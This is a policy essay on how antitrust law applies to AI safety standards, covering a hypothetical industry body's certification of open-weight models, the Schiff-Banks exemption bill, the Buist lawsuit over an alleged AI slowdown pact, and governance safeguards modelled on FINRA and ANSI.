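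The cloud companies could reply that each decided independently to require the certificate, to avoid legal risk and bad publicity. That may well be true, and TruePosition's first complaint failed because it did not rule out this possibility. A single cloud provider that required the certificate on its own would face even less antitrust risk, unless it had a near-monopoly.

The developer must also show that it needs the cloud companies to reach customers. A house has one gas supplier, but an AI customer can download an open-weight model and run it on rented machines or its own. If most businesses will only buy models through their existing cloud provider, those alternatives may be of little use to the developer, which could prove this with sales figures. SAFA would then defend the requirement as a safety measure. The developer's best reply would be that SAFA could have accepted other safeguards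 that work as well.

That reply might be even stronger in Europe, because SCK lost partly for refusing to accept equivalent guarantees. But researchers disagree about whether the developer's safeguard is equivalent, and a judge who is unsure may hesitate to order a cloud company to host a model that might help someone build a weapon.

### An AI standard that a state adopts

Suppose instead that New York writes SAFA's standard into its regulations, so that the developer can no longer sell there. The lobbying that led to this is immune from antitrust liability, whatever its purpose. If the reasoning in *Sessions* prevails, SAFA is also immune from liability for the harm that the regulation causes, even if somebody at SAFA lied about open-weight models.

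The developer can sue only for harm from other sources, so it has to separate those losses from the rest. Suppose it loses $30 million a year, $24 million from New York's ban and $6 million from customers in other states who left because it had no certificate. It could claim at most the $6 million, or $18 million after tripling, and would still have to prove that the standard was illegal.

By contrast, California's current law, SB 53, does not require anyone to adopt SAFA's standard, so a developer that loses customers for ignoring the standard loses them through private decisions. Petitioning immunity probably would not cover those losses, but the developer would face the same difficulties as with any voluntary standard.

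A state such as New York could also let SAFA decide which models may go on sale. Private companies that use a state's power have less protection from antitrust lawsuits than the state itself. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board run mostly by practicing dentists had told competitors who charged less to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court denied the board immunity because the state did not actively supervise it. New York would therefore have to actively supervise SAFA's decisions to protect SAFA from such lawsuits.

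A federal version would also raise constitutional questions. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that if certification became a legal condition for releasing a model, a private body could decide whether a company may sell its product. Congress generally cannot give private parties such power without keeping control of it.

Antitrust law otherwise provides little help to a developer that a state has shut out of the market. The developer could ask a court to strike down the regulation as arbitrary, or try to persuade the legislature to change it. Both are harder for a startup than for the companies that wrote the standard.

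### An AI standard adopted over a rival's objections

In the last case, the developer has joined SAFA and argued for its own safeguard, but the members vote it down and large customers then insist on the standard. Losing the vote does not prove a violation, since every standard leaves someone dissatisfied. The developer would need evidence that interested companies corrupted the procedure, as the steel producers did, and that customers left because of the result.

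Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not need to recruit 230 strangers if they wrote SAFA's rules, because they could give themselves enough votes. They would not get petitioning immunity that way. Allied's lawyer conceded that Allied would have had no immunity if the association's rules had let steel makers veto changes to the code. If the companies had no immunity, a court would hear the case, but the developer would still have to show that the standard did more harm to competition than good.

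The developer may find it easier to challenge a lie told to win a vote than the vote itself. It would have to prove that a member made a false statement or hid something important, and that the standard would otherwise have been different. Anyone could check the claim Robbins made about certification, but the claim that no open-weight model can be made safe is a prediction about a young science, and the person who makes it may believe it. Allied was sincere and still lost, because its conduct was plainly unfair. An honest majority that follows a fair procedure probably breaks no law by choosing the safeguards it already uses.

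Even a strong case may be decided too late to help an AI developer, because a model is usually out of date within a year. The Supreme Court decided Hydrolevel's case eleven years after the damaging letter, and Indian Head's eight years after the vote. A judge can suspend a standard while a case is pending, but the developer would first have to show that it was likely to win, and few judges would want to suspend a safety test before seeing all the evidence.

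## Whether AI companies should get an antitrust exemption

A developer that loses business because of a safety standard often has a weak case in court, and an antitrust exemption could leave it with no case at all. The leading AI companies want an exemption mainly so that they can discuss jointly slowing AI development, which raises concerns about collusion. Depending on its wording, the exemption could also protect an agreement that shuts out a competitor.

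### Who asked for what

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had begun working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind weeks earlier.

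The requests then seem to have grown. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" here means trying to create a barrier against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the two requests are consistent, because a company that wants to slow down and fears that a rival will overtake it needs either a law that binds everyone or permission to make a deal.

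### The Schiff-Banks bill

Congress had a bill on the subject before Amodei wrote his essay. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and two House members introduced a matching version. Schiff's office presented it mainly as a way to stop foreign adversaries from distilling American models. The bill also covers other risks, including weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human control.

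The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could exchange information or help one another with a listed risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or development of AI, if they first described the risk and the proposed restriction to the Justice Department.

A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Other purposes could account for no more than "an insubstantial part" of what it did.

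Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) calls this a "narrowly tailored" safe harbor that preserves the rules against price-fixing and monopolization. The bill's text supports that description only for exchanging information and help, because the clause that rules out price-fixing, monopolization and boycotts does not mention agreements to delay or limit AI.

This gap matters for smaller developers because the protected agreements could limit the use of "artificial intelligence" in general, not just the signers' own models. If the large cloud companies agreed not to host open-weight models without SAFA's certificate, an excluded developer could today compare them to the gas utilities that refused to supply an unapproved burner. Under the bill, the cloud companies could answer that they had agreed to limit the deployment of AI for safety reasons. They would still have to prove that they had almost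 no other purpose, which would be hard for a company like Google that sells competing models. A judge might also read the exemption more narrowly, but the developer would still start from a weaker position than it has today.

It might not even find out about the agreement. The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notice secret, and could use it only to decide whether to ask a court to stop them. If the companies proved their purpose, the government could stop them only by showing that the agreement would probably increase the overall security risk, not merely that it would harm competitors.

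Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls abuse "highly unlikely" because of the notice requirement and the burden of proof. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. The institute's May 2025 draft, which Felstead quotes, covered only sharing information and help. Congress could return to that version, or it could both extend the ban on boycotts to agreements on delay and let companies restrict only their own models. Either change would remove most of the danger to outsiders.

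The Senate sent the Schiff-Banks bill to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. At one point in 2026, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They are asking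 for triple damages and an injunction under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They say Amodei's essay was the offer and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were the acceptance. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's unwillingness to wait for one as proof of intent.

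The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

No ruling had appeared in the news by early December 2026. The claim looks weak, because executives can praise an essay without promising each other anything, and a company may lawfully slow down on its own. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement made the products improve more slowly. Lehane's confirmation of joint work is better evidence of an agreement, but that work concerned a standards body, and companies can agree on tests without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. If a court treated a request for a waiver as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason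 not to ask whether their plans were legal.

The lawsuit alleges only collusion. The plaintiffs are subscribers who want faster progress, but a smaller developer would gain if the leaders slowed down, and normally could not sue over an agreement that helped it. Even if the subscribers won completely, SAFA might therefore still be free to adopt tests that an open-weight developer cannot pass. If they lost because they could not prove an agreement, the ruling would not protect SAFA, since its founders would openly agree on its standards. The case would matter more to excluded developers if the court decided how far a safety purpose can justify an agreement between competitors.

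### What companies can do without a new law

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the debate over a waiver. Miller points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Felstead, who favors new protection, also thinks that joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably be legal under the rule of reason.

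Release thresholds are harder. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- **Each developer decides alone.** This carries little antitrust risk, even if the public presses all of them to pause.
- **The developers sign a contract to pause together.** A court might condemn this without examining its effects, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less.
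- **Each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor.** If one model fails, the auditor tells every developer to pause similar work. This is also risky, but an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- **A law requires the pause.** Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

SAFA could avoid much of the risk by asking a developer to hold back only its own failing model. That would be closer to an ordinary product standard than to the third version, in which one company's failure stops its competitors too.

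Supporters of an exemption reply that fear of antitrust law prevents useful cooperation even where the law would allow it. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. According to Just Security, companies' lawyers are unwilling to let researchers call their counterparts at a competitor about a newly discovered danger. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason for that limit.

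Much of this evidence comes from the companies or from people who want the law changed. Companies also have other reasons not to show competitors an unreleased model. Three of them have been planning SAFA for months without an exemption, so the law does not seem to deter large projects with time for legal advice. It more plausibly deters a quick call between two engineers.

### Guidance and review letters

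The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce this fear by explaining which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful. They withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and in 2026 asked the public what new ones should contain. Under the old guidelines, the agencies generally did not challenge a collaboration if its members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. They generally did not challenge a research collaboration, either, if at least three independent competitors were doing comparable research. Felstead doubts that either test would help the leading AI companies.

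The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants guidance specifically on AI safety and security, and the Mercatus Center wants it to cover standards and safety testing. ICLE, another free-market research group, proposes favorable treatment for joint safety standards in general, as long as they "remain open and nondiscriminatory". ICLE's proposal would help smaller developers most, because the leading companies would get favorable treatment only if they kept their standards open to other companies on equal terms.

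Guidance cannot stop a private lawsuit, so an excluded developer could still sue, as the subscribers in *Buist* could have even with guidance in place. Guidance would therefore help most with sharing information and writing tests, where the companies probably have a good defense already, and could do little to make a limit on the pace of development legally safe.

A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may say it has no present intention to sue, say it will sue, or decline to answer. Felstead thinks AI companies may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried. Just Security objects that reviews often take months, which is too long for an urgent warning.

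That objection doesn't apply to SAFA, whose founders could submit its rules before it starts work. In the eSIM case, the department's scrutiny led to a procedure in which carriers could not outvote phone makers, and the department could ask SAFA for similar protection. The department normally publishes the request and its answer, so a smaller developer could read the plan. A favorable letter would not take away anyone's right to sue, though judges might give it some weight.

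### Two older laws

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that sign a contract to do research together. As with standards bodies, courts must apply the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government on time don't face triple damages. Felstead thinks the act would cover designing safety tests together and exchanging technical benchmarks. But companies that talk informally get no protection, and the act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products or divide a market.

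Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore use this act to develop a biology test together, but probably not to agree to ban sales of models that fail it. An excluded developer would mainly lose the right to triple damages for harm from the research itself. Felstead would amend the act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, as long as the pauses were transparent, temporary and open to review. Those conditions would protect outsiders better than the secret notices in the Schiff-Banks bill.

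The Defense Production Act could give companies broader antitrust protection. Section 708 lets the president consult an industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defense. Companies can then use the agreement as a defense in an antitrust case. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Such an agreement could in principle cover shared information, tests, release thresholds and even the pace of development, if the president could tie them to national defense. An excluded developer would have much less chance of winning damages for actions the agreement covers. But it would have some protection in advance, because a federal official chairs the meetings at which companies develop the agreement, interested outsiders can submit their views, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive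 agreement would achieve the same purpose. These safeguards depend on officials taking them seriously. For now, the larger obstacle to an agreement is President Trump, who has rejected calls to limit AI. He might more readily approve an agreement to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

The table compares the options. The entries for the Defense Production Act assume that the government has approved an agreement on the subject.

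| Option | Sharing safety information | Common tests | Release thresholds | Limits on pace | An excluded developer's right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Mostly lawful | Mostly lawful | Uncertain | Probably illegal if companies agree on them | Unchanged |
| Guidance or a review letter | Clearer | Clearer | Possibly clearer | Little help | Unchanged |
| Research act | Covered under a research contract | Covered under a research contract | Research on them, but not a joint ban on sales | Not covered | Actual losses only, for covered work |
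| Defense Production Act | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Companies gain a strong defense |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Covered | Probably covered | Covered after notice | Covered after notice | Lost if the companies prove their purpose |

### What antitrust experts prefer

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collects the views of antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many of those wanted guidance or review letters. It quotes only seven answers, without attribution, so it shows a range of arguments more than the balance of opinion in the field.

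One respondent warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standards body could work under current law, which suggests that SAFA does not need an exemption. Several did not trust Congress to write a good exemption. At least one disagreed and wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

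The sharpest disagreement was about whether antitrust officials should consider safety at all. One expert objected to letting them weigh it against harm to competition, because the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case may forbid this and antitrust agencies know little about AI risk. If that is right, agency guidance cannot solve the hardest problem, which is that a slowdown that reduced competition would be illegal even if it saved lives.

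Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse. They propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership, which would allow some cooperation to continue without changing the law. But if the leading companies need an agreement to limit their pace, better-organized talks would not make that agreement legal.

The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for sharing urgent warnings, where it would harm excluded developers very little. Companies that want a common test can probably rely on a review letter. Limits on pace need a change in the law, but not necessarily an exemption. One of the Chamber's experts wants the government to regulate frontier models in advance instead. A legal limit would bind every developer it covered, including those that refused to sign a private agreement. An excluded developer would have no stronger an antitrust claim than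 under an exemption, but legislators would have to decide in public whom to cover, and the developer could argue its case before they voted.

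## Which procedures keep a standard open to competitors

Courts rarely help an excluded developer in time, so it matters a lot how a standards body works before it publishes anything. Over more than a century, such bodies have developed procedures to stop one group from writing the rules for everyone else. FINRA has its own procedures, and according to Stan, the founders of SAFA based their plan on FINRA.

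### The usual rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits private bodies that write standards and approves their work as American National Standards. ANSI (2025) has four main requirements:

- Anyone with a direct and material interest can take part. Fees must not be an undue barrier, and nobody has to join an organization to get a vote.
- No single interest may dominate. On committees that write safety standards, the traditional limit for any one category, such as producers or users, is a third of the members.
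- Approval takes broad agreement, for example two-thirds of those voting. The body must answer every objector in writing and show the committee any objections it could not resolve, so that members can change their votes.
- Anyone harmed by a procedural decision can appeal.

These rules prevent the crudest abuses, but they might not have prevented the defeat of Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit that lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies' 230 recruits made up at most 29 percent of the voters, which on its own is within ANSI's limit. A two-thirds rule would have made it harder for Indian Head to win, because it would have needed 523 votes. Requiring a large majority helps protect outsiders from bad new rules, but it also makes bad existing rules harder to change.

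The limit on each category also does little to protect small producers from large ones. Suppose a committee of 15 gives five seats to AI developers, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic take three of them. The committee meets the limit, but all other developers share two seats. ANSI allows extra categories, so open-weight developers could have their own. But if each kind of developer could then fill a third of the committee, developers could hold ten seats, leaving only five for users and independent experts.

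*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found no generally accepted definition of balance. Some bodies set quotas, but the International Organization for Standardization told its national members in 2019 not to, because industries differ too much. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, has no formal balance rule for its working groups. It charges no membership fee and lets anyone take part. Baron and colleagues consider its process effective, though Contreras has been its lawyer. Tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to develop this openly, since some of the work has to stay secret.

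The US government also favors open procedures. Circular A-119, which the White House's budget office (OMB) revised in 2016, tells federal agencies to prefer standards from open and balanced bodies over rules of their own. Agencies should also consider whether small companies can comply and whether fees keep them out of the drafting. But if no suitable standard of this kind exists, an agency may use one from a less open body, so SAFA's standard could enter federal rules because nobody else had written one.

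The World Trade Organization's code for standards bodies is meant to keep standards from becoming trade barriers, but it does not require a balance of interests among participants. Bodies that adopt it must normally give foreign companies at least 60 days to comment on a draft. That could help Cohere in Canada or Mistral in France, though a private body can decline to adopt the code, and only governments can bring a case to the WTO.

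SAFA does not have to follow ANSI's rules either. Its founders do have one incentive to adopt open and balanced procedures, because the 2004 act on standards bodies protects only bodies that have them. Contreras (2019) describes a case in which NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued a body that wrote standards for such tests. Symantec, which made security software, was one of the body's principal members. The body claimed the act's protection from automatic condemnation, but in June 2019 the Justice Department told the court that it was unclear whether the body qualified.

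### FINRA's board

According to FINRA, its board has 11 seats for public members, 10 for industry members and one for its chief executive. FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public members to outnumber industry members. Public members may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm.

Small firms choose three of the industry members, midsize firms one and large firms three, so the large firms cannot fill every industry seat. This division dates to 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange combined their regulation of brokers to form FINRA (SEC, 2009).

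The public majority is less secure than it looks, because if the ten industry members and the chief executive vote together, they need only one of the 11 public members to win. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, argues in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry still has substantial control. Nguyen and colleagues also mention "composition drift", in which changes in the public members' own conflicts of interest move the board away from the public's priorities.

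FINRA's supervisor, the SEC, can reject or rewrite its rules and hears appeals from firms that it punishes.

### The missing eighths

A scandal at NASD did much to bring about the public seats. In the early 1990s, NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. A dealer buys shares at one price and sells them at a slightly higher one, and the difference, called the spread, is a cost to investors. At the time, dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. If they all avoided odd eighths, such as $20⅛, the spread could not be less than 25 cents.

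In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that odd eighths were almost absent from dealers' quotes for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. They could not explain this by trading volume or other factors that normally affect spreads, and asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding. An investor who bought and immediately sold 1,000 shares would lose $250 at a 25-cent spread and $125 at a 12.5-cent spread. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest stocks suddenly began to use odd eighths, and spreads fell.

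In 1996 the Justice Department reached a settlement with 24 dealers, and the SEC censured NASD. The SEC found that the big dealers had too much influence over NASD, which had neglected signs of their misconduct. This influence had encouraged exclusion as well as collusion. The SEC also found that NASD had been hard on firms whose fast automated trading cost those dealers money, and had obstructed some firms that applied to join.

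According to Thomas, NASD then put regulation into a separate subsidiary, and the SEC required more diverse boards with seats for the public. But two outsiders had exposed the problem using public price data. If SAFA published its test results and its reasons for refusing a certificate, researchers could check whether it treated its founders' competitors fairly.

### Fewer small brokers

FINRA still has many small member firms, but their number is falling. It counted 2,832 firms with 150 or fewer brokers in 2025, down from 3,048 in 2021, while the number of larger firms rose slightly. The small firms' share of all brokers fell from 10.4 to 9.2 percent, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth*. FINRA thinks regulatory costs are one likely reason, along with competition, technology that favors larger firms, and succession planning.

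InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that small brokerage firms have long complained that FINRA goes after them because they cannot afford to fight back. But ThinkAdvisor (2025) found that over the previous five years the number of large firms fell by about 10 percent and the number of small ones by 6 percent. Meanwhile, the number of investment advisers, whom FINRA does not regulate, grew from about 13,500 to more than 15,000. Some brokers may have become advisers to avoid FINRA's rules, or because customers preferred advisers.

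A stricter conduct rule that took effect in 2020 did not cause the collapse some had feared. The securities lawyer Valerie Mirko told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that the number of firms had contracted only mildly. These figures are consistent with rules slowly pushing out small firms, but they do not separate the effect of the rules from other causes. They also weaken the evidence Thomas cites for fierce competition under FINRA, which is that 3,000 brokerage firms survive.

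### Thomas's design for AI

In April, Thomas wanted to give every member company a seat on the board of an AI regulator. He changed the plan in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Thomas would have member companies elect the industry's representatives, which makes it harder for one company to push through a rule that suits it. Independent members would outnumber these representatives by two or three. The government supervisor, rather than the member companies, would decide which companies have to join, since established companies would want to make that decision to their own advantage.

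Despite the independent majority, the industry could keep a critic off the board, because a new independent member would need the support of most of the industry's representatives as well as most of the sitting independents. Thomas wants this rule so that the industry respects the independents. On a board with seven independents and five industry members, a united industry would also need only two independents' votes for a majority.

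Membership would begin at 10^26 operations, California's compute threshold. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with high revenue, but the body would apply all its rules to every member. A developer with little revenue would have to follow them too, though it would also get a vote.

Companies that offer open-weight models to American customers would follow the supervisor's rules and stay outside the industry body. The supervisor could keep a register of approved open-weight models and test them at public expense. This is the plan's best protection against exclusion, because companies that sell closed models would not judge their open competitors. But a company that used a registered model would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous by further training.

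Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules, and that foreigners cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. Cohere would also be excluded, and its main complaint is that a few American companies define the rules for everyone. Nguyen and colleagues would at least reserve seats for allied governments.

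### Two objections to copying FINRA

The Cato Institute doubts that a private regulator would stay private. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman compared the government's role to a shotgun behind the door, which it hoped never to use. In 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and punishments. The more power a private body has to exclude companies, the more supervision the Constitution requires, and that supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

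Cato therefore proposes several private bodies, each specializing in one danger and answering to a federal agency that knows the subject. The federal testing center would set the thresholds and minimum tests, and only the government could make the final decision to keep a model off the market. Splitting the work would make it harder for the leading companies to control every test. But a general-purpose model might need approval from each body, and a small developer would struggle to send experts to all of them. Small telecom suppliers had the same problem when industry groups multiplied.

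The Washington Legal Foundation objects to the idea of a FINRA-like regulator for AI. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires. If that is right, Thomas's plan has a serious problem, because he relies on keeping politics out of AI regulation through a board that the president cannot remove.

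Morgan's foundation made this argument in a court brief, but it is not settled law. A narrower challenge had some success in 2024, when a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected the firm's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). An AI developer would also benefit from review before expulsion, since a ban of even a few months could ruin the company.

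Despite both objections, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still set up SAFA as a voluntary body. It would then have no government power to misuse, but a competitor it excluded could not appeal to a government agency.

### Results instead of methods

Fair representation on a standards board helps a smaller developer only if that developer can meet the resulting standard. This is more likely when the standard states the result a developer must achieve and lets it choose the method. For instance, a rule that a model must not help a novice make a biological weapon does not force every developer to adopt the kind of filter that Anthropic uses. OMB tells federal agencies to prefer standards of this type where feasible.

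There is little direct evidence that this keeps markets open, but the falling cost of filters shows why it might. If a rule had required Anthropic's January 2025 filter system, developers would have had to keep paying for it after a far cheaper one appeared about a year later.

The difficulty is checking the result. In his April essay, Thomas pointed out that a regulator can easily see whether a developer followed a procedure, but would have to run its own tests to find out whether auditors' results were valid. Nguyen and colleagues write that the science of testing advanced models is not settled. Where nobody can measure a danger reliably, a standard may have to prescribe some methods for now.

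A leading company could also propose requiring a result that only its own method can achieve, such as being able to switch off every copy of a model within an hour. No open-weight developer could do that. So someone has to ask whether the result is necessary for safety or merely describes how closed models work.

### Equivalent safeguards

A standard that prescribes a method can also accept others that work as well. Accepting alternatives is probably the most useful protection for open-weight developers, who could then remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of monitoring its users. OMB recommends that agencies consider accepting alternative standards, and the Dutch crane-hire scheme lost in court partly because it refused to accept them.

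The best evidence comes from generic drug companies' requests for drug samples. The FDA judges whether a company's precautions are good enough, and it has approved nearly every request. The FDA doesn't sell drugs, and Congress has given it a deadline for each decision. An AI standards body could copy both features by sending disputes to independent experts who must decide by a fixed date. It could also require them to explain any refusal.

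The experts might accept a safeguard that turns out to be weaker than the standard one. They could reduce this risk to the public by approving a new method for a limited time or for less dangerous models first. Competitors might also find that an alternative is permitted but unusable in practice, as Amphastar's witnesses said of the enoxaparin test. Large customers may also insist on the method they know.

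### Free shared tests

A shared set of tests that anyone can use for free would reduce the fixed costs that burden small developers most. Suppose a good biology test costs $20 million to develop and $300,000 to run. A developer that had to create its own would pay $20.3 million. With a shared test, it would pay $300,000, or nothing if the public also paid to run the test.

Nguyen and colleagues want AI companies to fund shared testing tools through an engineering organization such as MLCommons. ANSI's rules would also help, because they let a safety standard require independent testing but forbid requiring a particular laboratory or a product that only one owner can supply. If SAFA followed these rules, it could publish what an auditor must be able to do but could not name three approved firms in its standards.

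If developers can see the questions in a free test, they can train their models to pass, so a neutral laboratory would have to keep some of the questions secret. The leading companies could still gain an advantage by building tools that work best with their own systems. A free test can show a small developer that its model is dangerous, but the developer still has to pay for the safeguards.

### Duties that grow with the developer

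Lighter requirements for small companies also reduce fixed costs, but they are riskier, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as Google's. It makes more sense to reduce fees, reporting and paperwork audits for small developers than to let them skip testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

A duty that takes full effect at a size threshold can also discourage growth. American companies kept their public float down to avoid the audit of internal controls, and an AI developer might likewise hold back if a duty costing $10 million began the moment its revenue passed $500 million. Its share of the cost could instead be 2 percent of any revenue above $500 million, up to the full $10 million. It would then pay $2 million at $600 million in revenue and the full amount at $1 billion. Until then, a common fund could cover the rest.

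Thomas proposes raising such money through a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. A developer that used a hundredth of the computing power would bear roughly a hundredth of the charge. Because the money would not come directly from the leading developers, they would also have less influence over the body.

Large companies can get around size limits by working through a small affiliate, so California counts affiliates' revenue. Thomas would let the supervisor designate companies that had clearly structured themselves to avoid the rules. Leading companies could also support a generous exemption that ends just as a company becomes a serious competitor, so someone independent should decide where the duties begin.

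### Published competition assessments

Before adopting a rule, a standards body could publish an assessment of what it would cost companies of different sizes, which of them could not comply, and whether a less restrictive rule would protect the public as well. Leading companies would then find it harder to pass off an unnecessary restriction as a technical detail.

In its circular, OMB comes close to this by asking agencies to consider competition law and small companies before they adopt a private standard, but it does not require the standards body to publish an assessment. Australia went further in the 1990s, when its governments agreed to review about 1,800 laws. A law could restrict competition only if its benefits outweighed the costs and there was no other way to achieve its purpose. Australia's Productivity Commission later credited the wider reforms with a substantial rise in national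 output, but much of the rise came from infrastructure such as electricity and telecommunications, so it is weak evidence of what the reviews achieved.

An assessment takes time, which may be a problem if a new model can suddenly help people make weapons. A body could adopt an urgent rule first and publish the assessment within six months. The bigger weakness is that a body will usually find its own rule necessary. A competition authority would be a better judge, provided smaller developers were willing to show it their costs.

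### Expiry dates

A requirement can outlive its usefulness, as the 150-hour rule for accountants did. ANSI normally withdraws a standard after five years unless its authors revise or reaffirm it. In the Washington Examiner, the consultant Joseph Hoefer suggests that Congress vote after five years on whether to keep any compulsory AI regulator. The regulator would first have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest companies.

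Five years may suit an institution, but it is a long time for a technical rule about AI, so a requirement for a particular filter or test could expire after a year or two. A useful safeguard could then lapse because the committee is busy or divided, so a body might automatically extend rules against the worst dangers until it had finished the review.

Incumbents can defeat an expiry date by treating renewal as a formality. ANSI requires public comment before a standard is reaffirmed, but a small company may not have the staff to take part a second time, while a large one still employs the people who wrote the rule. When a private standard expires, its text also stays in the laws and contracts that have copied it. New York, for example, could keep enforcing a test that SAFA had abandoned.

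### Disclosure of interests

Disclosure takes little effort and works best against hidden interests. If customers had known that a competitor's vice president had helped write the letter about Hydrolevel's boiler part, they would have had good reason to distrust it. ANSI requires standards bodies to reveal on request whom each committee member represents and, if a member serves as an individual, who is funding their participation. This rule might have exposed the steel companies' recruits before they voted. But ANSI only encourages members to disclose relevant patents, and Momenta's behavior suggests that this is not enough.

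For AI, members should also disclose shares in developers, research grants, free computing power and job offers. The issue already arises in SAFA's search for leaders. 李 reports that the people discussed for scientific adviser included Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR. Few people have such useful experience without some connection to the companies, but other developers should know about those connections before an adviser helps decide whether their models are safe.

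Strict disclosure rules may deter some experts, though probably not many. A more serious limitation is that disclosure does not remove conflicts of interest that are already public, such as the fact that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models. When a committee decides whether an open-weight competitor's safeguard is good enough, experts from these companies can explain what they know, but they should not vote.
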